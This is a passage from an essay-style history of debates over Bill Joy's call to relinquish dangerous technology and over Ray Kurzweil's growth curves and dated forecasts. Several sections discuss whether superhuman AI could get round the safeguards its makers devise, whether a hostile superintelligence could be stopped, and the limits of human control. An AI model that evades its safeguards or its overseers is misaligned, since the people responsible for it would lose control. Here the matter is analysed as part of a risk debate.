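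The biological weapons treaty is also a worse example than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and this was public knowledge by the time Joy wrote. The treaty had no inspection system, and negotiations to add one collapsed in 2001. Still, it seems to have helped make such weapons shameful, and few countries are known to have pursued them since. A ban can therefore reduce a danger without ending it, which helps against ordinary weapons but much less if a single violation could kill everyone.

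Joy was more candid about the difficulty of controlling nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed placing nuclear work under an international agency, but the plan failed. He was struck that the Los Alamos physicists kept working after Germany, the enemy they had feared, surrendered. He attributed this mostly to momentum, and thought commercial competition would carry researchers along in the same way. He also admitted that control was a simpler problem in 1945. Inspectors could tell most military nuclear work from civilian work and could measure radioactivity, whereas a laboratory that designs medicines looks much like one that designs a plague.

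Checking that everyone had stopped would therefore require inspections "on an unprecedented scale", including online, and people would lose privacy and companies their secrets. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like doctors' Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it. But he had a serious reservation about his own proposal, telling Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development.

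Joy never specifies what scientists should give up, which is the essay's biggest gap. He thought rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing, so he did not want to end genetic engineering, and he went on working on software. Without a list of forbidden research, no one can say what society would lose through relinquishment or whether anyone could enforce it. His critics mostly assumed that he meant whole fields.

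### Kurzweil's reply

*Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil 2000), published six months later in October, agreed with most of Joy's warning and objected only to his remedy. Kurzweil said he had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention and often ended up defending him against people who thought such technologies impossible.

Kurzweil first argued that the dangerous technologies and the beneficial ones are the same. The techniques that give doctors human insulin and better AIDS drugs will also let a routine laboratory make a deadly germ. He quoted "one observer" who wrote that modern technology is a single system, so people cannot keep the good parts and discard the bad. He then revealed that the observer was Kaczynski, the same trick that had caught Joy in Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski that the benefits and dangers cannot be separated, but thought the benefits were much larger.

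Kurzweil also argued that a ban on a broad field would drive it underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners" such as terrorists would have the expertise to themselves, while those who obeyed the ban would lack the knowledge to defend everyone else. He thought giving up technological progress would also be economic suicide for a country or a company.

The second argument is stronger when the research is easier to hide. It is convincing for genetics, where a small laboratory can do a great deal, but weaker for the most advanced AI. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. A rival government could do this, but terrorists in a basement could not. Smaller groups will also be able to train today's models as the cost falls, so a ban might delay the research but not prevent it for ever.

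Kurzweil supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would ban particular designs rather than whole fields. For example, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, proposed that engineers never build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Another example was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which a tiny machine does not store the instructions for copying itself. It has to get them from a secure central computer, which can withhold them. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, police surveillance and new defensive technologies.

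Kurzweil used computer viruses as his test case. When they first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks. Programmers developed defences, and Kurzweil estimated that the damage came to much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not kill people, but thought this strengthened his case because people would respond far more intensely to something deadly.

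The Covid-19 pandemic tested this claim. Governments closed borders and schools, and scientists developed effective vaccines within a year. The response was about as intense as it could be, but the virus still killed at least seven million people. Computer viruses are a poor guide because programmers can study a successful attack and repair the damage, which isn't possible with a threat that people have to stop the first time.

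Kurzweil says he and Joy agreed that technology should continue to advance and disagreed only about how narrow the bans should be. In October 2005 they wrote a newspaper article together, arguing that scientists should not have published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Both men could support this form of relinquishment, which was limited to a particular piece of knowledge. Sam Altman's recent call for limits on self-improving AI is similarly narrow.

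### Two other objections

Max More, the Extropian philosopher who had answered Vinge, replied to Joy before Kurzweil did, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy", since six billion people would never all agree to it. He accepted Kurzweil's narrow limits but pointed out that reckless developers would ignore those too. He concluded that open societies should develop the dangerous technologies faster, so that they would have the best defences when others misused those technologies.

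More also made an ethical case that went well beyond Kurzweil's. Ageing and disease kill people every day, which he called the "serial extinction" of humanity, and he argued that anyone who delays technology that might stop this is responsible for deaths. Over 50 million people died each year around 2000, so if the technology could have saved all of them, a ten-year delay would have led to about 500 million avoidable deaths. Counting only the roughly six billion people then alive, the delay would still have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about eight percentage points. More would have replied that relinquishment would not lower it at all, and that partial relinquishment would raise it by disarming responsible people. His factual disagreement with Joy about whether a ban would work therefore matters more than how each of them counted the dead.

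More added that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival. He found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate" and valued knowledge and overcoming human limits more. A person may reasonably take that risk with his own life, but More gives no reason why the billions of people who do not share his values should have to take it too.

More also scolded Joy for not doing his reading, and complained that Joy gave the Foresight Institute no credit for its work on the dangers of nanotechnology. But Joy does discuss the institute, as well as Drexler's safeguards, which Joy thought naive. More mistakenly wrote that the conversation that alarmed Joy was between Kurzweil and Moravec, when it was between Kurzweil and Searle.

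Michael Dertouzos, who ran the Laboratory for Computer Science at MIT, rejected relinquishment for nearly the opposite reason. In his MIT Technology Review column *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he argued that nobody can tell where a technology will lead. Engineers built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to save money by sharing computers, but it succeeded because it let people share information. People still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society. He thought it was arrogant to decide in advance which discoveries to forgo.

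He also doubted that intelligent machines were coming. He wrote that faster chips would not make computers smarter, just as you don't become brighter "if you move your arms faster." He thought researchers should wait and see whether the danger was real.

However, we cannot assume that a technology will be safe if nobody can predict its effects. Waiting for evidence is sensible when the first accident is small, but Joy's main worry was that the first accident with things that copy themselves might not be. Dertouzos, like Chislenko with his "very fast insects", underestimated how much computing power would matter.

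Kurzweil and Dertouzos both opposed Joy, but Kurzweil wrote to the magazine to disagree with Dertouzos. In their exchange, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, they differed over whether machines were already getting smarter. Kurzweil described talking with a German speaker through a computer that translated both of them aloud. Dertouzos replied that such systems worked only in narrow settings and had no common sense. He said that any claim that machines would or would not become intelligent was a belief.

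One reason Dertouzos was calm about misuse was that he thought the proportion of good people to evil ones stays about the same. He wrote that a technology, like an axe, is good or bad depending on who holds it. Joy's argument holds even if that proportion never changes. If one person in ten million were willing to kill everyone, there would have been about 600 such people in 2000. They would have been no great threat to humanity while the worst any of them could do was plant a bomb, but they would be if each could release a plague.

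### "It will be us"

In his reply to Joy, Kurzweil asked who could be sure that robots cleverer than people would stay friendly, but did not pursue the question. The specific safeguards he described were for nanotechnology, and in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* he admitted that they would not work on AI. Merkle's design, for example, is safe only because the tiny machines are not intelligent enough to get round it.

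Kurzweil (2006) argued that nanotechnology can protect people from engineered viruses, and intelligent machines can protect them from nanotechnology. But if a machine is more intelligent than you and wants to destroy you, he said, "there is really not much you can do about it". He proposed that society live by its best values, such as democracy and the free exchange of information, so that the machines it produced would have them too, but admitted that this was not foolproof.

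Kurzweil had two reasons for expecting machines to pick up good values. First, many companies develop AI in small steps, and each step has to win customers, who do not want products that harm them. Second, he expects people to connect their brains to AI, so that there will be no separate race of machines to fight. His 2024 book, as quoted in Human Life Review, describes expanding the brain with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud". Max More had recommended the same thing in 2000, comparing it to a company adopting a rival's invention that it cannot suppress.

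The market weeds out products that obviously hurt their buyers, but it does much less about harm to others or harm that appears years later. In *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay on Kurzweil's own website, Hall (2006) noted that corporations already relied on decision software that no manager understood. He thought it would be a very short step to software that made better decisions than the managers, at least for the company's profits. Customers and shareholders would welcome that. Every step towards dependence in the Kaczynski passage would also win market acceptance, because people take each one for its better results.

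Merging with machines can protect people only if it happens before machines become much more capable than people. So far, AI has advanced quickly, while brain implants remain experimental devices for a small number of patients. Even if the merger came in time, only the machine part of a person would keep growing, and Kurzweil expects human thinking to become largely nonbiological. It is not clear that a person whose decisions came almost entirely from software would still control that software.

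Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, liked *The Singularity Is Near* but thought it failed on this subject. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) answered the claim that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us" by asking, "But which of us?" He expected it to be the rich and powerful, and then everyone else if they allowed it. He thought that without regulation, the gaps in intelligence between people would grow wider than the present gap between people and their pets, while people kept all their competitive instincts.

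Kurzweil usually answers worries about inequality by saying that information technology quickly becomes cheap enough for nearly everyone to have. He has been right about access, since anyone with a phone can use a capable AI model. But a handful of companies train the strongest models and decide how they behave, and cheap access gives users no say in that.

Hibbard also noticed an inconsistency in Kurzweil's position. Kurzweil wanted an open market for AI and argued against "secretive government programs" to control it, yet in the same month he and Joy were asking for secrecy about the influenza virus. Surely nobody would have preferred an open market in nuclear weapons, either. If AI is more dangerous than the virus or nuclear weapons, as Hibbard believed, it needs at least as much regulation. A defender of Kurzweil could say that AI has thousands of uses and a virus genome has few, so secrecy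 about AI would block far more good uses. That is a fair reason to regulate AI differently, but it does not show that the market will be enough.

Hibbard also objected to the claim that greater intelligence "will always find a way to circumvent" safeguards devised by lesser minds. He agreed that a more intelligent machine would find a way out of a cage, but replied that engineers could design it not to want to get round its safeguards. This is the idea behind alignment, and Bostrom had made much the same point to Vinge. It is a better answer than Kurzweil's, though engineers would have to be sure that they had given the machine the right aims. Hibbard expected some people to build machines that broke the rules, and he wanted machines that followed the rules to help find and eliminate the ones that didn't. This was close to Kurzweil's own plan for nanotechnology, and Hibbard could not see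 why Kurzweil had not applied it to AI.

### Cautious optimism

Kurzweil acknowledges the danger. In an interview with Lev-Ram (2017), *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, he called biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI "potentially existential risks". He added that, judging by history, technology helps people more than it hurts them. That is true of the past, but a technology that eventually killed everyone would also have a good record until then, so a good record doesn't rule out an existential risk.

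In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced technology, published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This was a small, temporary relinquishment, and Kurzweil declined to sign the letter. Kurzweil (2023) explained in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague, and that those who paused might fall far behind those who did not. He wanted safety measures that would not delay advances in medicine, education and clean energy.

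The letter's vague wording was easy to fix. European law now puts extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation, which people can at least check. Competition was the harder problem. The Guardian (2023) reported that more than 30,000 people had signed the letter but that it won no pause. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised it, blamed a "race to the bottom" among technology companies. He and Kurzweil therefore agreed that competition would keep companies from stopping, but Kurzweil took this as a reason not to ask them to, while Tegmark thought somebody should make them.

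A year later, in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an extract from his new book, Kurzweil (2024) conceded that military powers will have strong incentives to race for superintelligence, because it could decide a war and bring enormous wealth, and that they may neglect alignment in the race. In 2000 he had treated competition mainly as the reason nobody could risk stopping, but now he also counted it as a source of danger. That concession weakens his argument about the market, since the same pressure to please customers pushes companies to release products early.

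He also gave up hope that people could follow what a superintelligence was doing. Even if a Go program far better than any human could explain its moves, he wrote, the world's best player would not fully understand the explanation. Most of a superintelligent AI's decisions would be just as hard to understand, and it would become unclear what human control meant. People who told an AI to stop a nuclear attack would have to decide how much freedom to give it, and a system able to stop such an attack could also launch one.

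Kurzweil's position improved in one respect. In 2005 he had said that no purely technical strategy would work against a hostile superintelligence. In 2024 he praised research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which aims to make an AI report all the relevant information it has instead of what it predicts people want to hear. He did not say that such work would be enough, and he still thought the most important safeguard was to improve human government and institutions. But he now wanted people to work on making AI safe and aligned with human wellbeing, which is much closer to what Hibbard had asked for.

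Kurzweil still makes the arguments about the market and about AI being "us", though he now introduces the first as "one hopeful argument". He concludes that people should be "cautiously optimistic". He grew up among people who thought nuclear war almost inevitable, and he takes comfort that it never came. But only a few governments have ever had nuclear weapons, which are hard to build and fairly easy to detect. Joy had given much the same reasons for thinking that the newer technologies would be harder to control. Kurzweil also wants the powers of AI to be "broadly distributed" so that they reflect the values of humanity as a whole. That would answer Hibbard's question about whose values count, but it would also put those powers within reach of the small groups that Joy feared.

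## Ray Kurzweil's growth curves and dated forecasts as evidence

Kurzweil expects AI to do everything a person can do by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive by 2045. He published the first date in 1999 and the second in 2005, and he has kept both. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Kurzweil also relies on a hardware trend, and he plots it as a graph of the falling price of computing. He said in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that he had used this graph for most of his predictions.

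The graph is good evidence that computing gets cheaper at a fairly steady rate. Using it to predict when machines will reach human level takes several more steps, and the evidence for those is much weaker.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls the pattern behind the graph the law of accelerating returns. He says in *The Singularity is Nearer* that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), he compared this to biological evolution, which also uses each new ability to produce the next. His recent example is engineers using today's AI chips to improve the design of the next ones.

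Kurzweil's claim is broader than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He plots how many calculations per second a dollar buys, after inflation, for machines built from electrical relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. The vertical scale is logarithmic, with each step ten times the one below, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

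The first and last points on Kurzweil's graph give the average doubling time. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, Kurzweil gives them as 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar, for a German computer of 1939, and 130 billion, for a recent Google chip that his graph places in 2023. The second figure is about 19 quadrillion times the first, which is 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 1.55 years.

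Kurzweil writes in his book that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. That rate fits only the years since 2005, in which he counts an 11,200-fold gain. Between 1939 and 2005, doubling took closer to twenty months on average, so growth has sped up a little.

In an essay excerpted in Bownds's *How AI will transform physical world* (2024), Kurzweil puts the best hardware of late 2023 at 48 billion calculations per second per dollar and a newer Nvidia chip at over 500 billion. Using either as the final chip would change the long-run average doubling time by less than a month.

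Kurzweil's growth curve is less smooth than he suggests. He told Bessemer's audience that computing had improved by the same amount every year for 80 years. But in *Will our children become cyborgs?*, polymath07 (2024), a blogger who used to make software run faster for a living, noted that the chart is flat from 1978 to 1988 and took another five or six years to catch up. He also pointed out that a "calculation" is an inconsistent unit, since some machine instructions take six times as long as others. Google's chips can only be rented, so their place on the chart is an estimate. AI chips also get much of their speed from using less precise numbers, which makes them hard to compare with older machines.

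Other analysts have found slower growth. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found a tenfold gain in instructions per dollar every 5.6 years. The LessWrong post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* mentions recent estimates of two to three years per doubling, but its author thinks they are a poor guide to the future. The difference matters for any forecast that depends on a hundredfold gain, which takes 6.6 doublings.

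| Basis | Doubling time | Time for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| First and last points of Kurzweil's graph, 1939–2023 | 1.55 years | 10 years |
| Kurzweil's figure for the gain since 2005 | 1.34 years | 9 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's series | 1.7 years | 11 years |
| Slower recent estimates | 2 to 3 years | 13 to 20 years |

### Where the brain goes on the curve

Kurzweil gets a date from the graph by marking the computing power of a human brain on it. In his 2005 book, he based this figure mainly on three estimates, each scaled up from a small part of the nervous system. The best known, by Hans Moravec, starts with the retina, which detects edges and movement about ten million times a second. Moravec judged from his work on robot vision that a computer needs about a hundred instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second in total. The brain weighs 75,000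 times as much as the part of the retina that does this processing, so he put the whole brain at roughly 10^14 instructions per second.

The second estimate, from a simulation of hearing, was also about 10^14, and the third, from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, was 10^15. Kurzweil then used 10^16 to be on the safe side. He thought that copying a particular person's mind, neuron by neuron, might take 10^19.

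All three estimates assume that the rest of the brain computes about as intensively as the part that has been modelled. Nobody could check this, because nobody had a working model of the regions that plan or reason. Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, makes the same complaint about charts that mark the brains of various animals along the curve. He accepts the growth in computing but asks how anyone decided where to place the brains.

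By 2024 Kurzweil had lowered his estimate of the calculations per second needed to match the brain from 10^16 to 10^14, according to polymath07's review of the new book. This is defensible, since two of his three original estimates had given the lower number, but it also saved a forecast that would otherwise have missed its date. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2025, or by about 2020 with specialised chips and borrowed time on idle computers. On his own graph, $1,000 bought only about 1.3 × 10^14 in 2023, even with a specialised chip. Brain-level hardware at that price is due in the early 2030s under the old estimate but arrived in about 2022 under the new one, a difference of nine or ten years.

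In the Science Friday interview, Kurzweil gave a third figure, saying he had thought that human abilities would need about a trillion (10^12) calculations per second and that this would happen in 2029. But by the numbers he had just quoted, a trillion calculations per second cost less than $10 in 2023. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, which the curve reaches in about 2028, but he did not explain why a mind should become possible at that price.

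### The calculation behind 2045

Kurzweil's date for the Singularity comes from a calculation in his 2005 book, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs step by step. Ten billion human brains, each performing 10^16 calculations per second, would have a combined capacity of 10^26 calculations per second. Kurzweil expected the world to be building at least that much computing power every year by the early 2030s. He thought $1,000 would buy that much by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's production would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together, and he called this the Singularity.

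AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be a billion. If machines equal to all of humanity in the early 2030s would not transform the world, it is unclear why machines a billion times more powerful would. The figure makes more sense as an upper limit, a level by which something drastic should surely have happened.

The calculation also no longer gives 2045. Going from 1.3 × 10^14 in 2023 to 10^26 requires more than 39 doublings. That would take until about 2076 at the rate since 2005, or until about 2084 at the average rate since 1939.

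The forecast date moves so much later because Kurzweil expected the doubling time itself to keep shrinking. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he described exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth. In 2005 he wrote that even if he had underestimated the brain's computing capacity a thousandfold, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. At the actual rates, an error of that size would mean a delay of 13 to 15 years.

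Some evidence supports Kurzweil. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites two researchers' estimates that the world's total computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. But total capacity also grows because people buy more computers, and Kurzweil's calculation already includes an increase in spending.

Kurzweil nevertheless writes in his 2024 book that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". He can say so partly because he has lowered both his estimate of the brain's computing power and how far he says minds will expand. He now describes the Singularity as people merging with AI and expanding their minds "many millions-fold", rather than a billionfold. A million brains at 10^14 calculations per second each come to 10^20, which $1,000 should buy by about 2050, close to his date for the Singularity.

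### From hardware to a mind

Kurzweil has always said that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". In 2005 he expected brain research to produce the software about a decade after the hardware arrived. Scanners were getting sharper and databases of brain data were doubling in size every year, and he thought working models would soon follow the data. AI Impacts objects that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so he could not show that the software would be ready by 2029.

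Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this step in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. Allen had paid for a large brain research institute, so he knew how slowly the work went. He and Greaves argued that a law of accelerating returns describes the past and could stop holding. They also thought that understanding the brain would get harder as the research advanced, because each discovery reveals more detail to explain and requires more specialised knowledge. They called this the "complexity brake". They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but expected it well after 2045.

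Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week or so later. He compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict how a gas behaves although nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He also argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of information, which compress to about 50 million because so much of it repeats, and only part of that concerns the brain. The genome therefore cannot specify each of the brain's trillions of connections separately, so they must come from a modest number of designs that repeat many times and then learn from experience.

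The genome's size limits how long the brain's starting instructions can be, but they could still be hard to work out, because even a short computer program can behave in ways that take years to understand. The comparison with gases is also weak. Physicists can derive how a gas behaves from the motion of its molecules, but Kurzweil has no similar derivation for the behaviour of inventors.

Each side turned out to be partly right. Neuroscientists still cannot explain how the brain reasons, as Allen and Greaves expected. But engineers built capable AI without that explanation, by making fairly simple artificial neural networks very large and training them on enormous amounts of text. This supports Kurzweil's view that a simple design can learn complicated things, although he had based his date on a different route. By 2024 he was telling Bessemer's audience that AI had enough computation but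 now lacked good data, for which he had no sixty-year growth curve.

Kurzweil's curves and forecasts can't show whether the machines will be dangerous, because calculations per dollar don't measure what a machine will try to do or whether its owners can stop it. Joy and Kurzweil accepted much the same curves but disagreed about what to do. Kurzweil's 2024 book has a separate chapter on the perils. According to a 2025 Cato Institute review, it covers people who misuse AI, goals that its makers specify badly and harmful methods that an AI picks up in training. These could all happen with today's hardware, and better hardware wouldn't make them certain.

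The curve matters for how long people have to prepare. If a laboratory spends $100 million on computing to train a dangerous model today, the same amount of computing should cost about $100,000 in 13 to 15 years, even if nobody finds a more efficient method.

### Do the curves flatten?

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts technological change, has argued since the early 2000s that Kurzweil mistakes S-curves for exponentials. A population of rabbits on a new island grows exponentially at first, then slows as it runs out of food and levels off. In the standard version of this curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit has been reached. At 1 percent of the limit, the rate is only 1 percent lower than in a true exponential, a difference too small to detect in real data. At half the limit, the rate has fallen by half. So a long straight line on a logarithmic graph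 could be either an exponential or the early part of an S-curve.

Kurzweil agrees that each individual technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one takes over each time, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and that the laws of physics leave room for many more. Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012) contrasted this argument with the view that chips had about three generations left, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain. Kurzweil's graph shows a larger gain than that since then, so he was right to dismiss the warning.

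He was wrong about how it would happen, though. He expected computers built from molecules to replace flat silicon chips, but manufacturers kept the silicon and added more processors that work in parallel. Some parts of the hardware also improve more slowly than others. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory capacity and the speed of moving data in and out of memory doubled only about every four years. A fast processor that has to wait for data does less useful work than you would expect from the number of calculations it can do.

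Modis has a stronger case against another of Kurzweil's graphs, which plots milestones from the whole history of life and technology, such as the first cells, the first mammals and the invention of printing. The gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. Critics said that Kurzweil had picked the milestones to fit the pattern. In 2005 he answered with fifteen lists from different sources, which showed the same pattern. But most of those lists came from a 2002 paper by Modis, who had fitted an S-curve to the same events and concluded that the rate of change was near its peak.

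The writer Kevin Kelly found a simpler problem with the milestone graph. It plots how long ago each event happened, and people remember many more events from the recent past than from the distant past. The milestones therefore always seem to cluster near the year someone draws the graph. A historian could have drawn the same graph in 1900, and it would have put the Singularity shortly after that year.

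Modis tried to test the pattern in 2021. He wrote that if it held, the previous twenty years should have produced about five milestones as important as the transistor or nuclear energy, and that he could find none. This test could at least count against Kurzweil, but it depends on Modis's own judgment of what qualifies as a milestone. A year later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which many people would now count as one.

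The historian Michael Bess makes a different mathematical objection in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*. Kurzweil claims that a twentieth century's worth of progress would next take 14 years, and then seven. If the time keeps halving, then less than thirty years from now a whole century of progress would take about eight hours. This is a good reason not to extend the claim about progress in general, but it does not affect the price of computing, which has a roughly constant doubling time and never becomes infinite.

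Kurzweil supports his law with dozens of other graphs, from DNA sequencing to internet hosts. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* argues that he has cherry-picked them and ignored the many technologies that don't follow the law. The speed of passenger aircraft, for example, has barely changed since the 1960s. Kurzweil could answer that his law is about information technology, but then it cannot guarantee the medical and material progress he also forecasts.

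### Looking for the Singularity in the economy

If machines were about to transform the world, some sign of it should appear in the economic figures. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, looked for it in a 2021 paper called *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*

Nordhaus reasoned that very cheap computing speeds up the whole economy only if it can replace other things. If a restaurant's computers become a thousand times cheaper and can do the cooking, the restaurant can serve many more meals, but if they can only print the bills, it saves a little money and still needs as many cooks. Where computers can't replace other things, the economy grows only as fast as the parts they can't improve. So Nordhaus checked, among other things, whether productivity was growing faster, whether a rising share of income was going to the owners of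 capital, and whether computers and software made up a rising share of that capital.

Most of his tests indicated that a singularity was not approaching. Productivity growth was not accelerating. The shares of capital and of information technology were both rising, as the theory requires, but so slowly that the economic takeoff would be at least most of a century away.

Kurzweil's economic forecast also failed. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited*, he argued that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. From 2002 to 2024, it clearly exceeded that rate only in 2004 and in 2021, when it was recovering from the pandemic. Jones (2024), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, shows that American income per person has risen by about 2 percent a year since 1880. That growth rate hardly changed even as computing became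 many quadrillions of times cheaper.

Kurzweil says the official figures miss much of the benefit, because a free search engine or a better phone adds little to measured output. That is true, but the hidden growth would have to be enormous to change the result. A better defence is that Nordhaus's data come from before AI could do much office work. His test depends on whether computers can replace people, and for most of the twentieth century they could replace very few. The economic record is therefore strong evidence that cheap computing alone does not cause a singularity, but much weaker evidence about machines that can do most jobs.

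### Grading the predictions

Kurzweil has made many predictions with dates attached, so people can check them. In October 2010 he graded 147 predictions about 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent, the figure his admirers usually quote. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes it too, but adds that some independent estimates are much lower.

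Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organized the most careful independent grading. He split the book's chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong to grade them. Nine people finished the work. Each received the statements in a different random order and marked as many as they liked on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. They made 531 judgements, about three per statement. Armstrong published the results in January 2013. The volunteers chose true or weakly true in a little over 40 percent of their judgements, and false or weakly false in slightly more.

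Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 predictions that the same book had made for 2019. Only about a quarter of the judgements were "true" or "weakly true", and about half were "false". For instance, Kurzweil had expected keyboards to be rare by then and people to use virtual-reality displays in their glasses and contact lenses all the time.

Kurzweil and the volunteers disagreed mostly about how generously to read a prediction. He had written that by 2009 people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery. When a critic marked this wrong, he replied that people carried computers in their shirt pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. A reader in 1999 would not have expected that to count. His "essentially correct" group also includes predictions that came true a year or two late. Without that group his score falls to 78 percent, so lateness explains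 only a small part of the gap between his score and the volunteers'. The two sides also divided the text differently, and a long prediction that is half true can pass when graded as a whole but include a failure when its parts are graded separately.

The volunteers had no reputation to protect, so their figures are the better guide. Even so, 40 percent is respectable for detailed predictions made ten years ahead, since random guesses would nearly always be wrong. The scores don't measure how difficult the predictions were, and a forecaster can raise his average with easy ones, such as predicting that computers will get smaller.

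Kurzweil's accuracy also varies with the kind of prediction. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* credits him with striking accuracy on claims that follow from cheaper computing, and finds his chapters on society and the economy the weakest. The failures in Armstrong's lists are similar. Kurzweil is good at predicting what machines will be able to do, and much worse at predicting what people will buy, wear or put up with. His 2029 forecast is mostly about what machines will be able to do, but his 2045 forecast also requires very large numbers of people to connect their brains to computers. The fall in his score between the ten-year and twenty-year predictions is another reason to trust the 2045 forecast less.

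### 2029 and 2045, seen from the end of 2026

Kurzweil recalls that when he first forecast human-level AI by 2029, Stanford held a conference where experts guessed, on average, that it would take about a hundred years. If he remembers correctly, his forecast has already done much better than theirs, even if human-level AI doesn't arrive by 2029.

Kurzweil has two tests for 2029. One is the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell from written conversation that it isn't human. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who had five-minute chats with a human and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the machine as the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil prefers the harder version in his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, in which three judges each question the machine and three people for two hours apiece. He said in 2024 that once a machine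 can pass, it will have to hide how much better than people it is at most things.

His other test is whether AI can do everything any human being can do, and the evidence from November 2026 is mixed. That month AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that in the same month an AI system at OpenAI found exactly how fast the work of multiplying large tables of numbers must grow with their size. The question had been open for more than fifty years, and many researchers had expected a different answer. A month earlier, an internal Anthropic model had refuted two assumptions on which computer scientists had built a large body of theory.

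Also in November, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

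AI can settle a problem from 1859 and still fall short at a research group's office work because the two tasks require different abilities. Someone can check whether a proof is right, so a system can try thousands of approaches and needs only one to succeed. Nobody can check a research report that way. Its author has to decide what is worth saying and recognise when a first draft is poor enough to discard, and the models were bad at this. Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation whose staff set the standard themselves, so the percentages could differ elsewhere. But by Kurzweil's own wording, one ordinary job that AI cannot do is enough to show that what he forecast has not yet arrived.

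The forecast for 2029 is therefore still open, and no longer looks extravagant. AI has improved at mathematics faster than almost anyone expected, and an average of 82 percent is not far from the level of an acceptable employee. But real systems are far better than people at some work and worse at other work, which Kurzweil's graph could not have predicted because it puts people and machines on a single scale. If AI does meet his test by 2029, he will deserve credit for the date but not for the method, since the hardware came later than he projected and the software came from a different source.

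The 2045 forecast differs from the 2029 one because it depends on people merging with machines. Kurzweil told Bessemer's audience that people would connect their brains to the cloud in the early 2030s, at a much higher speed than today's implants allow. No device is close to doing this. If the 2029 forecast comes true and the 2045 one is late, people will live alongside superhuman machines for years without the merger that Kurzweil counts on for safety.

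## The Singularity Institute's turn from hastening superintelligence to warning against it

In Kurzweil's projections, the Singularity arrives whether or not anyone aims for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought someone would have to build it, and at twenty he set out to do so himself.

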